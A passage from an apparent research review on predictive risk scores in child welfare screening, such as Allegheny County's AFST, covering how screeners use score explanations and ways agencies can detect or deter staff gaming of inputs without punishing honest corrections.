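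Staff achieved this while knowing little about the model, which counts against the idea that they need its details to depart from it. The 20-point gap depends on the assumed rule, though Cheng and colleagues found that staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off from 10 up. The researchers also used the corrected scores, so some of the apparent disagreement during the software fault was with scores nobody had seen. A smaller gap is an improvement only if staff left out the right families. The AFST was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but staff were also trying to judge other things, such as whether a child was safe that day.

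In the Colorado trial, seeing scores may have improved workers' decisions. Teams that could see them investigated Black children less often, by about 13 percentage points. Only 170 Black children took part, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Cheng and Chouldechova show that simple comparisons can mislead. Allegheny staff investigated referrals about Black children more often than referrals about white children with the same displayed score, but the software fault and other differences between the referrals accounted for the gap.

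### What screeners did with reasons

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave screeners reasons for a score and observed how they used those reasons. The team worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a model much like the AFST. Vaithianathan, who led the work on that model, co-wrote the paper.

Three teams first made decisions on real past referrals, with a score from 1 to 20 as their only information from the model. They tended to disregard the score when they disagreed with it. One team said a surprisingly high score had led them to look again at the family's history. Another said they didn't understand the score well enough to use it accurately: "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

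The researchers then built several displays and tested four of them with 13 screeners. Each screener read callers' accounts from past referrals, with the names changed, alongside scores and invented family data. After each case they said which displays had helped:

| Display | What it showed | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case details | How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% of cases |
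| Factor distributions | What past children with a given score had in common, and how often they were later in foster care | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if the screener altered some of the factors | 16.4% |
| Factor importance | Which factors mattered most to the model in general | Never |

The case details are a case-level explanation. For a model that adds up weighted features, the simplest version of the method behind them gives each feature this contribution:

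contribution = weight × (this child's value − the average value)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each past referral adds 0.2 to the score and the average child has five past referrals. The display compares each child with that average, so a child with two past referrals gets 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6. The display would list the two referrals as a "protective factor", although each of them raised the score. A screener who doesn't know about the comparison could easily misread this.

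A list of reasons for a score is useful only if social workers understand the features on it, and some features confused people even when the calculation was correct. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had greatly lowered the score, and couldn't see how that protected a child. Later work from the same project, *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), uses child welfare screening as an example of where developers should make features clearer.

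The 91.8 percent figure measures what screeners liked. Zytek and colleagues didn't measure whether screeners' decisions improved, because the family data were invented and there were no real outcomes to check. Every screener had the displays, so there was no comparison with screeners who saw only the score. The explanations made some screeners trust the model more and others less. Screeners most often trusted the model because its score agreed with what they already thought. The researchers saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct the model's mistakes.

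Explanations didn't make up for a lack of expertise. In a separate test, 12 data and social scientists with no screening experience used the same displays. They said they had relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One who couldn't make sense of a case wrote that they would "completely defer to the model here".

Studies in other fields also give reason to doubt that explanations improve decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. It also cites work showing that explanations can mislead people. A screener who is given a list of reasons may therefore become more confident without making a better decision.

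### Which information helps?

The evidence best supports telling workers what the score predicts and which facts it leaves out. The workers in the Colorado trial knew both, and they used the score well enough that children seem to have benefited. The Larimer teams had trouble using a score whose meaning they didn't understand. The EU's AI Act also expects people who oversee high-risk systems to understand them roughly as well as the Colorado workers did. The evidence is indirect, because the trial had no second group of workers who lacked this knowledge.

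Giving workers access to the underlying records has firmer support. In Allegheny County, that access is probably why staff could reach sensible decisions despite wrong scores. A similar scoring fault could do much more damage if an agency removed access to save time, or if new staff stopped reading the files because the score seemed to summarise them.

Screeners want a list of the reasons behind each score and say they use it, and it might expose faulty data, but no study here shows that it leads to better decisions. There is even less reason to teach screeners every weight. The Larimer screeners never found a general ranking of factors helpful while deciding a case, though they thought it might be useful in training. They saw the sandbox mainly as a tool for supervisors reviewing past decisions. It would also help a dishonest screener more than any other display, since it shows what to change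 to get a different score. An agency could keep it away from the hotline without taking much from honest staff.

A trial could randomly assign some teams a bare score and others a score with reasons, but it would have to be large, because the difference between the two groups is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a score and having none. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many children, or nearly 19,000. At the rate of the Colorado trial, one county would need almost six years to reach that number.

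Testing whether workers catch errors would be quicker. Researchers could take referrals from cases closed long ago, so that no child would be at risk, and put deliberate mistakes into some of the scores. Half the screeners would get a list of reasons for each score. If the screeners with reasons rejected more of the wrong scores without also rejecting more of the right ones, the list would be helping them judge the scores, not only making them more confident.

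## What can an agency do besides withholding information?

Version 1 of the AFST ignored the allegations on the current referral, so a screener couldn't lower a score by picking a milder category. This defence against gaming didn't depend on secrecy, but the county gave it up in 2018 at the request of its staff.

### Inputs that workers cannot alter

The county said it left allegations out because screeners could weigh them without help, a reason unrelated to gaming. But screeners had long relied heavily on the allegation in their decisions, and Vaithianathan and colleagues suspected that screeners found a score without it less credible. In the early 2017 survey, only half of the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it "yielded" to its staff because the change increased their confidence in the score.

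The county therefore accepted a new way to game the tool in return for more trust. It may not have gained all of that trust. Almost three years later, some of the workers whom Kawakami and colleagues met still thought that allegations had little or no effect on the score, so including allegations can't have made those workers trust it more.

The change may also have made the model more accurate. The department says Version 1 ranked about 70 percent of pairs of children correctly when it launched, compared with 76 percent for Version 2. But the developers also changed the statistical method and added birth records, so allegations may explain little of the gain. To find out, the developers could retrain the model without allegations, as the ACLU's auditors did with juvenile probation records. If accuracy barely fell, the main reason to keep allegations in the model would be staff confidence.

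Even a model that doesn't use allegations depends on which household members the screener lists. An agency could identify them from birth and benefits records instead, but those records would miss a boyfriend who moved in last month. It could also give less weight to the inputs that workers control, much as the manipulation-resistant models tested in Kenya allow for data that people can easily change.

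The more a model relies on old records, the less its scores reflect recent changes in a family. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) talked with 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors about ten ideas for redesigning the AFST, though not every worker saw every idea. One supervisor asked how to balance a father's jail term ten years ago against his productive life now. A worker with that complaint has a motive for corrective gaming, so an agency that removes her control over the inputs should give her another way to raise it.

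On a scored assessment, the worker's ratings are the data, so the agency can't eliminate them. It can replace some impressions, such as how cooperative a parent seems, with facts that a reviewer can check, such as the number of earlier reports. The form would then leave out some of what a caseworker learns by visiting the family.

### Rules for entries and reruns

A written rule about who belongs on a referral makes gaming easier to recognise, but workers also have to find the rule sensible. In the redesign study, workers complained that the AFST protocol made them include relatives who had no bearing on the child's safety, even dead ones, and believed these relatives distorted the score. A screener who left out a dead relative would break the rule, but probably without harming anyone.

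The county could keep such people on the record and have the software ignore their history if the screener ticks "deceased" or "no contact with the child". A supervisor can check a death fairly easily. "No contact" would be a new discretionary input, and a screener who wanted a lower score might tick it too readily.

The county could use its log of runs to show the supervisor the first score, the final score and what changed in between. If a screener adds an uncle from across town and the score rises from 17 to 18, the supervisor can ask why she added him. This would take little effort and still allow honest corrections, but it would miss a screener who chose her entries strategically before the first run.

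Evidence from banking suggests that repeated runs are worth watching. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. The ratings used only "hard" information, which left no room for an officer's personal impression of the customer, but loan officers whose incentives depended on loan volume still manipulated them. In an earlier version, they found that officers used multiple trials to get loans over the cut-off, and that loans with more trials were more likely to default. If the officers had only been correcting mistakes, the extra trials shouldn't have predicted defaults. Screeners have no such financial incentive, so more of their reruns are probably innocent.

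A strict limit on reruns would stop a screener from correcting the record when a caller phones back with the father's real name, and a run that timed out might use up one of her attempts. A looser rule would allow any number of runs but require a short reason for each change to the people or allegations after the first score. A dishonest screener could invent a reason, but the agency would have it in writing.

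An agency can also have one person record the case and another decide it. Allegheny County does this only in part, because the screener who enters the data also recommends a decision. If a second worker entered the data, she would have only the first worker's notes of the call. The extra step would also take time, and in late 2017 the county's hotline was too short-staffed to follow its normal procedure. On a scored assessment, colleagues can rate the child together, as the Wisconsin agency did with 7ei, but this takes several people's time.

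### Making open disagreement easier

The AFST's designers required a written reason for an override partly to make workers stop and think. They also wanted workers to use the text box to report wrong scores. But Kawakami and colleagues found that workers doubted whether anyone used what they wrote. One supervisor usually got no acknowledgement. When replies came, they tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers gave up sending feedback.

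Unanswered complaints can also leave real errors in place. If analysts had checked each complaint about an odd score against the family's records, they might have found the AFST's software fault sooner.

A simpler override form could offer a list of common reasons and one line for comments. The analytics team could promise to reply within a week and say whether it had found an error. The form can still take some effort. In the earlier example, the effort and risk of gaming were equivalent to 17 minutes of a worker's time, so she will still prefer an override that takes 15 minutes if both are equally likely to work. A one-click override might encourage supervisors to dismiss scores without thinking.

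Managers could also stop treating the number of overrides as a measure of performance and look instead at what happened to the children. In the redesign study, four of six workers thought confidential feedback on their past decisions would be at least somewhat helpful. The other two feared managers would use it to watch them. One supervisor suggested counting only what happened within 90 days, because later events, such as a mother's death, may be unrelated to the screening decision.

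Sometimes workers reject a score because they dislike the only action it leads to. In 2019 the county's Department of Human Services suggested support outside the child welfare system for the high-scoring teenagers whom staff often screened out. With that option, a screener who sees no point in investigating a truant 15-year-old would have less reason to reject the teenager's score.

An agency could go further and let workers adjust the inputs openly. One of the ten designs allowed them to add or remove factors and see a new score, and all eight workers who discussed it expected it to help. This could make the tool easier to game, but workers suggested safeguards that would show the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with a written explanation. A screener could then discount the father's old jail term without removing him from the record.

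This would suit corrective gaming, where the worker usually has a reason she can defend, but it would do little about a worker who only wants to avoid another investigation. Two screeners also worried at first that they lacked the education to adjust the score or would do so in a biased way.

Adjusting scores also creates a statistical problem. The developers estimated the weights with every feature included, so an adjusted score of 12 may not indicate the same risk as an ordinary 12, though a supervisor could easily assume it does. The researchers didn't build a working version, and they leave open whether such adjustments would cancel out the benefits of having a model.

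### Separating pay from ratings

An easier override would help less with CANS, where a higher rating brings foster parents more money. The Wisconsin agency could instead stop using caseworkers' ratings to set payments. For example, it could raise the basic rate for everyone and reimburse extra costs that foster parents can document. That would overpay some foster homes and might make it harder to find homes for the children who need the most care.

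An agency could also have an independent assessor rate the child only to set the payment, while the caseworker fills in CANS to plan the child's care. The assessor would cost money and know the child less well, and foster parents would still have a reason to exaggerate to the assessor. But the caseworker would no longer need to inflate the ratings that a therapist relies on.

A smaller change would be to guarantee foster parents the same payment for, say, a year after a child improves. They would then not lose money at the next six-monthly assessment for helping the child recover, and caseworkers would face less pressure to keep ratings high.

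### Telling staff part of the model

An agency can teach its staff which features the model uses without revealing the weights. This would give a dishonest screener in Allegheny County little help, since the list of features is already public. Teaching staff what information the model lacks is safer still, because nobody can change a score with a fact the model doesn't use. One Allegheny screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems who got a low score because the child's treatment had been in another county. Staff screened the referral in anyway. A new screener who had been taught about this gap would know to ask about treatment elsewhere.

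Some workers want to know more about how the tool reaches a score. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that knowing the top three influences on a score would make the tool feel more collaborative. In the redesign study, six of eight workers liked a display of what the model had and hadn't considered, and one supervisor thought it would help justify an override. A bare list of factors might not be enough, though. When a screener saw "mother's fourth referral" on a sample display, she wanted to read the reports, because all four referrals could be about the same incident.

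The software could show these factors only after the screener has locked the people and allegations on the record. She couldn't use the list to choose her entries for that family, but she could apply what she learned to the next family. The hotline received 11,751 GPS referrals in 2017 and had 23 screener positions in 2019, or about 510 referrals per position a year. After seeing that many lists, an attentive screener would know a good deal about the weights.

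The software could combine the screener's entries into a single line, such as "details of this referral", and list only the family's stored history item by item. This would hide the weights that are most useful for gaming the tool, but the screener could still notice if a jail record belonged to a stranger with the same name. She would then need a way to reopen the record, and the software would need to keep both versions.

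An agency can use practice cases to teach judgement without disclosing the model's weights. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening child maltreatment reports with AI predictions, faster than on the real job and with no real family affected. The novices came to disagree with the predictions in much the same way as experienced workers, drawing on details in the case narratives that the model didn't have. This doesn't show that their decisions were better, since experienced workers can be wrong too.

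Allegheny County used case scenarios in its original training, and 29 percent of surveyed screeners called them the most helpful part. By late 2022, researchers were designing new training materials with the county's workers, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022). A practice version of the tool would also let curious staff experiment without altering live referrals. But if it gave real AFST scores, staff could easily use it to work out the model's weights, so the county might prefer a similar model with different weights.

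### Looking for gaming without punishing corrections

In 2019 Allegheny County was developing software to alert analysts when the values of a model input changed significantly. The software was meant to catch faulty data, but it could also flag a sudden fall in neglect allegations and a rise in milder ones. The cause might be gaming, a new recording rule or the start of the school year, so analysts would have to ask hotline staff before drawing conclusions.

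Tests for scores bunched at a threshold can't identify individual workers. In the earlier example of 850 referrals a year with an honest score of 17, each of 23 screeners would handle about 37. If one screener raised a tenth of hers to 18, she would change about four scores, too few to distinguish from chance. The county might be able to use such a test to detect a problem at the hotline, but not to justify reprimanding a worker.

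A log of reruns does identify individual screeners, so it can also lead to false accusations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screeners change 500 referrals after seeing the first score, 25 to game the tool and 475 for honest reasons. The software sends an alert whenever a change moves a referral across a threshold, as 20 of the gaming changes and 38 of the honest ones do. About two thirds of the 58 alerts are false alarms. If managers punished everyone who set off an alert, screeners would learn not to correct mistakes when a score was near the threshold. It would be safer to treat an alert as a reason to recheck the record.

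Random audits don't single out people who make corrections. They could use the blind review of call notes described earlier, or recordings of the calls if they exist. In the earlier example, gaming stopped being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passed 22/300, or about 7.3 percent. If the county audited one referral in ten and reviewers caught three quarters of the gamed ones in the audit, the chance would be 7.5 percent, just above that threshold. At 20 minutes each, auditing a tenth of the 2017 GPS referrals would take about 390 hours, roughly a fifth of one full-time job. Without recordings, reviewers would miss anything the screener also left out of her notes.

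Reviewers of scored assessments could start with forms that don't match the caseworker's notes. But mismatches like those Saxena and colleagues found are only a reason to ask the worker about them.

### Which measures suit which tools?

In this table, "tried" means only that an agency or research team has used the measure. No study described here has tested whether any of the measures reduces gaming in child welfare.

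| Measure | Scored assessments | Predictive risk models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out data that workers enter | Rarely possible | Yes, at some cost in staff confidence | Tried for allegations, in AFST Version 1 and in Colorado |
| Write clear rules for each entry | Yes | Yes | Tried, in State A and Allegheny County |
| Store every version or run | Yes | Yes | Tried in Allegheny County, proposed for CANS |
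| Limit reruns, or ask for a reason for late changes | Yes, for changed ratings | Yes | Proposed |
| Share or separate the work of recording and deciding | Yes, by scoring as a team | Yes | Tried with 7ei, and in part in Allegheny County |
| Simplify overrides and answer feedback | Yes, if overrides work in both directions | Yes | Overrides tried, simpler forms and prompt answers proposed |
| Let workers adjust inputs openly | Possibly | Yes | Proposed |
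| Separate payments from workers' ratings | Yes, for CANS | Seldom relevant | Proposed |
| Teach features and blind spots | Workers already see the items | Yes | Tried in the Colorado trial |
| Show the main factors after locking the record | Little use | Yes | Factor lists tried in Larimer County, locking proposed |
| Provide practice cases | Yes | Yes | Tried in Allegheny County's training and an online experiment |
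| Monitor entries and audit a random sample | Yes, against case notes | Yes, against call notes or recordings | Comparison with notes tried by researchers, the rest proposed |
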